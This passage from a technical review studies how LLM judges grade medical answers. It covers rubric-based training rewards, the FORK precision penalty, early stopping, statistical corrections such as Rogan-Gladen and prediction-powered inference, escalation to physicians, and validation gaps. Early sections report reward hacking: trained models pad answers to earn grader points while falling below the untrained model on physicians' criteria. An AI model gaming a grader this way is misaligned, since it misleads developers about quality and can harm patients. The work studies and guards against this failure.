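| Training reward | Detailed criteria | Physicians' agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
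| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Length limits and heavier weights did almost nothing. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss without rewording them, so part of the problem is how the points are added up. But asking the judge for one overall score was simpler and worked as well as the full method. Every version scored far below the untrained model on the criteria the physicians agreed on, probably because adding material still earned points in other groups.

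Training by imitation did better. When the team trained the same model to copy a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, its score on the agreed criteria rose to 66.3. This fits the expectation that choosing among a few answers does little harm, but the benefit could also have come from whichever model wrote the answers.

### Penalizing unnecessary and false sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a penalty for padding. Their reward, called FORK, combines recall (R), the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, with precision (P), the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. In its basic form,

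reward = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

An answer scores 0.32 if it meets 80% of the criteria but only 20% of its sentences are useful. An answer with 60% on both measures gets 0.60. To discourage repetition, the sentences that address the same criterion split one point of credit equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a cut-off that the grader sets.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

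| Training reward | Criteria met | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | – |
| Criteria met | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| With general criteria against padding and errors | 37.6% | 4.3% |
| With heavier weights for things to avoid | 36.4% | 8.5% |
| With new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 10.6% |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 68.0% |

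The standard reward made answers nearly four times as long as the untrained model's, while FORK made them about one and a half times as long. On HealthBench, the judge preferred FORK's answers to the untrained model's 74.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the standard reward.

These preference figures depend heavily on the judge's instructions. When Ryu and colleagues gave the judge a different prompt, the win rate of one variant of their method rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. FORK did well with both prompts, but the team didn't publish the standard reward's result with the second prompt, so the 3.1% may be partly due to the first prompt.

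FORK also uses the rubric to determine what is necessary. If no criterion covers a correct warning, the warning earns no credit and lowers the answer's precision. This could teach a model to leave out advice that a physician would want, and only a physician reading the answers would notice.

### Stopping early and collecting new grades

A developer can also stop training before quality falls. Another common method, the KL penalty, lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behavior. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping early and gave no better result for the same amount of change in the model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty strong enough to restore the score on the physicians' agreed criteria also kept the model from learning much.

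It is hard to know when to stop training because the training grader's score usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, two medical and two scientific, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's rubric score did. But the panel's rubric score can rise while the answers get worse in other ways, so the signal protects against the grader's mistakes but not against gaps in the rubric.

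New expert grades could address both. A developer would train the model for a while, have physicians grade its latest answers, update the grader or the rubric, and resume training. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final true score by β · d · ln k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. Physicians would need to grade answers from late in training, because those are most likely to contain errors that the grader has learned to reward.

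## Combining automated grades with a sample of expert grades

Expert grades can improve measurement as well as training. Physicians may have time to grade only 200 of a system's 10,000 answers. An automated grader can score all 10,000, but its average may be too high or too low. Combining the two sets of grades statistically often gives a better estimate of the system's average score than either set alone. This estimate can't identify which answers the automated grader got wrong, so a hospital that wants to stop bad answers also has to choose which answers physicians should read.

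### Correcting an average with known error rates

In the worked example near the start, the grader passed 90% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and its errors canceled out because the system was right 80% of the time. If only half the answers are correct, the same grader passes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% of them and overstates the system's accuracy by 15 points.

Anyone who knows the two pass rates can undo this error. If θ is the true share of correct answers, then

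reported share = 0.9 · θ + 0.4 · (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (reported share − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4)

A reported share of 0.65 gives θ = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, the correct value. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, from a 1978 article on estimating how common a disease is when the screening test makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval.

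The formula's denominator, here 0.5, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers at the same rate. Because the formula divides by J, a J of 0.5 doubles any error in the reported share.

In practice, developers have to estimate the pass rates from answers that experts have graded. Suppose they have 100 answers that experts graded correct, 100 that experts graded incorrect, and 10,000 machine grades. The corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about ±11 points. Averaging physicians' grades of 200 randomly chosen answers from the system would give an interval of ±7 points. The corrected estimate is less precise because it uses the expert grades only to estimate the pass rates, and not to estimate the share of correct answers directly.

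A better grader makes the correction more precise. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected estimate can improve on the same number of expert grades alone. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers has to be right at least 85% of the time to meet it. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between general-purpose chatbots, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another general benchmark.

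### Why borrowed error rates can mislead

The Rogan-Gladen formula would save the most work if a developer could measure a grader's pass rates once and reuse them for every new system. Lee and colleagues show that reusing the rates is valid when only the share of correct answers changes. For a system that is right 80% of the time, our grader reports 80%, and the formula leaves that figure unchanged.

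Reusing old pass rates fails when the grader's pass rates change. The fluent system in the worked example was right 78% of the time, but the grader gave it 83.4% because more of its wrong answers passed. Correcting that score with the old pass rates gives 86.8%, which is even further from 78%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy on the questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table shows each method's estimate of that difference when Mistral Large was the judge.

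| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from the incorrect ones. Using the same error rates for both models made a wrong result look more convincing. Using separate rates avoided that mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful.

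Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the systems, with a confidence interval. This would have exposed the problem in biology, but it does not guarantee a good correction. On math questions, the judge's J values for the two models were not clearly different, yet correcting both with shared error rates turned a true difference of +0.3 points into −8.9.

These were exam questions with known answers, and nobody seems to have run the same test on clinical free text. But clinical graders also behave differently from one task to another, as Claude did in the study by Buckley and colleagues. A developer should therefore expect error rates measured on exam questions to be wrong for patients' messages until a sample of expert-graded messages shows otherwise.

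### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, makes fuller use of a random sample of expert grades. The estimate is

average machine grade on all answers + average of (expert grade − machine grade) on the sample

Suppose the automated grader passes 65% of 10,000 answers. Physicians grade a random 200 and accept 48% of them, while the automated grader passes 63% of the same 200. The physicians' rate is 15 points lower on this sample, so the estimated share of all 10,000 answers that physicians would accept is 65 − 15 = 50%.

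The calculation can also start from the physicians' 48%. The automated grader passed 63% of answers in the sample and 65% in the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse answers. The method therefore raises the physicians' figure by two points.

The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √(variance of the differences / number of expert grades + variance of the machine grades / number of machine grades)

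With thousands of machine grades, the width of the confidence interval depends mainly on how much the differences between expert and machine grades vary from answer to answer. If a grader scored every answer exactly one point too low, the method would remove the error completely because the difference would always be the same.

When half the answers are correct, the differences between our grader's grades and the physicians' have a variance of 0.2275. This is only slightly below the 0.25 variance of the physicians' own grades, so adding the automated grades makes the 200 expert grades only as informative as about 215. If the grader were right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, the variance of the differences would fall to 0.05, and the 200 expert grades would be as informative as about 909.

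A poor grader can make matters worse. If it passed 60% of incorrect answers instead of 40%, the 200 expert grades would be worth only about 172. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the machine's contribution a weight:

estimate = expert average on the sample + λ · (machine average on all answers − machine average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the automated grades. The best value is estimated from the data, and for our grader it is about 0.54. The table shows how many expert grades alone would give the same precision as each method gives with 200 expert grades.

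| Method | Passes 90% of correct and 40% of incorrect answers | Right 95% of the time on both |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 200 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen formula | 74 | 771 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 215 | 909 |
| With the best weight | 274 | 971 |

Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found the weighted version more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen formula for pass-or-fail grades.

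If we repeat the calculation with the Mayo Clinic judge's error rates and 10,000 machine grades, unweighted prediction-powered inference would make 200 expert grades as informative as about 570 would be alone. With the error rates of the judge in the Polish exam study, they would be as informative as about 270. A good judge can save physicians a lot of work, but the savings depend on the task and can be small even when raw agreement is 84%, as it was in the Polish study.

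The method has three conditions that developers could easily break:

- The expert sample has to be random. If physicians grade only the answers that look suspicious, the average difference will describe suspicious answers and not the whole set.
- Nobody may have used the sampled grades to train the grader or adjust its prompt, because the grader would then look more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere.
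- The sample has to come from the system under test. The −15 points in our example apply to a system that is right half the time. Subtracting 15 points from the score of a system that is right 80% of the time would give 65%.

The Rogan-Gladen formula would give the right answer in that last case, provided the pass rates had stayed the same. A developer who can get a random sample of expert grades for every system should use prediction-powered inference, preferably the weighted version. The Rogan-Gladen formula is useful when new expert grades are impossible to get and good evidence shows that the pass rates are stable.

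Even the weighted version can't fully make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The estimate had the right sign, but the interval excluded the true lead of 4.8 points. All of these methods treat the experts' verdicts as the truth, so they estimate what a panel of physicians would have said, including any mistakes the physicians share.

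### Sending uncertain answers to experts

To protect individual patients from bad answers, a hospital needs more than a corrected average. It can use escalation, in which the automated grader handles the answers it is confident about and sends the rest to physicians. Li and colleagues see this as a more promising role for LLM judges than replacing clinicians.

Escalating uncertain answers to physicians requires a measure of the automated judge's confidence. This could be the probability the judge assigns to its grade, how often it gives the same grade when asked again, or whether several judges agree. The hospital then has physicians grade a sample of answers and looks for the confidence level above which the judge agrees with the physicians often enough, for instance 95% of the time. Physicians grade every answer below that level.

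Suppose an automated grader grades 1,000 answers, 700 with high confidence and 300 with low confidence, and gets 35 of the first group and 90 of the second wrong. Physicians who reviewed the 300 low-confidence answers would correct 90 of the 125 errors, assuming they made none of their own. If they reviewed a random 300 instead, they would correct only about 38.

The method misses the other 35 errors because the judge is confident about those answers, so nobody reads them. These errors may also be the most dangerous. If a judge has learned an outdated dose, it will confidently pass an answer that gives that dose. Li and colleagues warn that overconfident grades can create false reassurance. LLM judges may also never report uncertainty, as with two of the strongest judges in the German study, which never abstained.

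A panel of judges can also agree on a wrong grade. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) considers three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, it would be wrong 11.4% of the time. The 0.6 is an assumption based on research in which LLMs gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, which is not quite the same as a correlation.

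Their formula is equivalent to treating the three judges as one judge on 60% of the answers and as independent on the rest. We can use the same assumption to see what would happen if a hospital escalated every answer on which the judges disagreed.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Sent to physicians | All three judges wrong, so not sent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | about 380 | 3 |
| Correlation of 0.6 | about 150 | 91 |

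With correlated errors, the system would miss about 30 times as many errors, but it would look better to the hospital because physicians would have far fewer answers to read.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues call this the shared ignorance problem. It is worst when the judges come from the same model family as the system that wrote the answers, so Li and colleagues recommend judges from different developers. But those judges may have been trained on much of the same text, so the hospital would still have to measure how often they are wrong about the same answers.

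The best protection is for physicians to also read a random sample of the answers the judge was confident about. In the example above, 5% of the confident grades were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about five wrong grades and alert the hospital to the problem. Grades from the escalated answers can't replace this sample, since those answers are harder than average.

### How researchers have validated medical judges

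Few studies collect enough expert grades to use any of these methods well. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of LLM judges in healthcare, published up to January 2026. Thirteen involved no human experts. The other 36 had a median of three experts, and only five had 20 or more. Some of those experts wrote reference answers or looked over the results afterward instead of grading the same answers as the judge, so these figures probably overstate how often researchers checked a judge directly.

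Tests for bias were rarer still, and 36 of the 49 studies ran none. Three tested whether the order of answers mattered, two tested for self-preference and one for a preference for length. None tested whether a judge can distinguish minor errors from life-threatening ones, or whether its grades stay the same over time. None examined whether the judge had the patient's history or used it properly, even though advice that is right for one patient can be harmful for another. About 40% of the studies did not publish their prompts, so other researchers can't replicate those studies exactly.

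The larger review by Li and colleagues, which covers 134 studies up to February 2026, shows how much the choice of expert standard can matter. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Matching any one expert is an easy test, because when two experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches one of them. Most of the evidence in the review is retrospective, drawn from archived cases and benchmarks rather than care in progress.

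Li, Akhtar and colleagues respond to these gaps with MedJUDGE, a framework with stricter requirements as the risk to patients increases. A chain or panel of judges may be wrong up to 30% of the time in research and teaching, 10% when a person checks the output before any clinical use, and 5% when the output directly affects care. Under the framework, developers should also keep adding experts until each new one changes the measured agreement by less than 0.05.

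The general idea is sensible, but little evidence supports the exact limits. The 30% limit comes from HealthBench, where physicians' agreement reached an F1 of 0.73, which the review interprets as a disagreement rate of about 27%. F1 is not an agreement rate, so the conversion is rough. Li, Akhtar and colleagues describe their limits as starting points that still need testing. An overall error rate also treats all errors alike, but a judge that is wrong 4% of the time could be unacceptable if most of its errors were missed overdoses.

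### Studies that would fill the gaps

Existing studies can't isolate the effect of using real questions instead of invented ones because their questions, rubrics and graders all differ. A better study would start with real questions and have clinicians write an invented version of each, with the same medical problem and the same correct advice but in the tidy style of a benchmark. The same systems would answer both versions, and the same physicians and automated graders would score the answers with the same rubric, though no physician would see both versions of a question. The study would test whether the gap between automated graders and physicians grows more on the real versions than the gap between one physician and another does.

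Such a study would need about 680 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 90% to 85%, or somewhat fewer if results within matched pairs tend to be similar. In *Medieval*, a 2026 project that Bokov and colleagues describe, blinded experts assessed answers to 685 real and simulated questions. Its data could be a useful start, but comparing the real and simulated questions would isolate the effect of realism only if both sets covered the same medical problems.

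Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five open LLM judges graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Their average accuracy was 97.6% on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, 70.0% on how much harm it could cause and 68.2% on whether it left something out. The 97.6% may overstate the judges' ability, because serious faults were rare and a judge could score well by always choosing the most common label.

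Checking each specialty separately takes many more expert grades. If true agreement is about 90%, physicians have to grade roughly 140 answers per specialty to measure it to within five points, or about 4,200 answers for 30 specialties, each scored on every criterion. Researchers could start with the specialties and criteria in which a wrong grade would do the most harm, and report the others as untested instead of including them in an average.

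Random samples are a poor way to find rare, dangerous errors. If one answer in 1,000 contains a potentially fatal error, physicians would have to read about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Planting errors is far more efficient. Farrow and colleagues and Ghafouri have both done this, but in Farrow's study models wrote the errors, and the reviewers often disagreed about which ones mattered.

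In a stronger test, specialists would write the errors, and other specialists would confirm how dangerous each one is without knowing what had changed. Like Ghafouri's test, it would include the correct version of every answer. If a judge caught all of 300 planted errors, we could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of errors like them. It might still miss errors that models make on their own, so the test should also include real ones from incident reports and answers that clinicians have rejected. One reason for concern is that, according to the review by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the concepts had been altered.

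Companies sometimes change a model without announcing it, which may change a judge's grades. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend regularly regrading a fixed set of cases and investigating if the results move by more than 5%. If a hospital instead drew 100 new answers each time, a judge's measured agreement would shift by five points or more roughly a quarter of the time by chance alone, even if its true agreement stayed at 90%.

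The system that writes the answers changes too. To separate the effect of that change from the effect of a new judge, researchers can have the new judge grade old answers and the old judge grade new answers, with physicians grading a sample of the new ones. They also need to update the experts' grades when guidelines change, or some of the judge's correct grades will be counted as errors.

Even physicians' grades are only predictions of whether an answer would help a patient. Li and colleagues suggest testing automated judges in "silent mode", where they grade answers during real care but nobody sees the grades. Researchers could later check whether clinicians followed, changed or ignored the answers the judges rated poorly, and whether those patients had more medication errors, revised diagnoses or unplanned returns to the hospital.

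Outcomes would be difficult to interpret without randomization, because sicker patients prompt harder questions and do worse whatever the answer, and a dangerous answer does no harm if the clinician ignores it. A trial could randomly assign clinics to work with or without a judge that blocks poor answers. But if blocking them reduced serious harm from 1% of patients to 0.8%, a trial that randomized individual patients would need about 35,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and one that randomized clinics would need more. Clinicians' decisions are a more practical place to start, because a changed prescription or an extra test is much more common than a serious injury and appears in the record within days.
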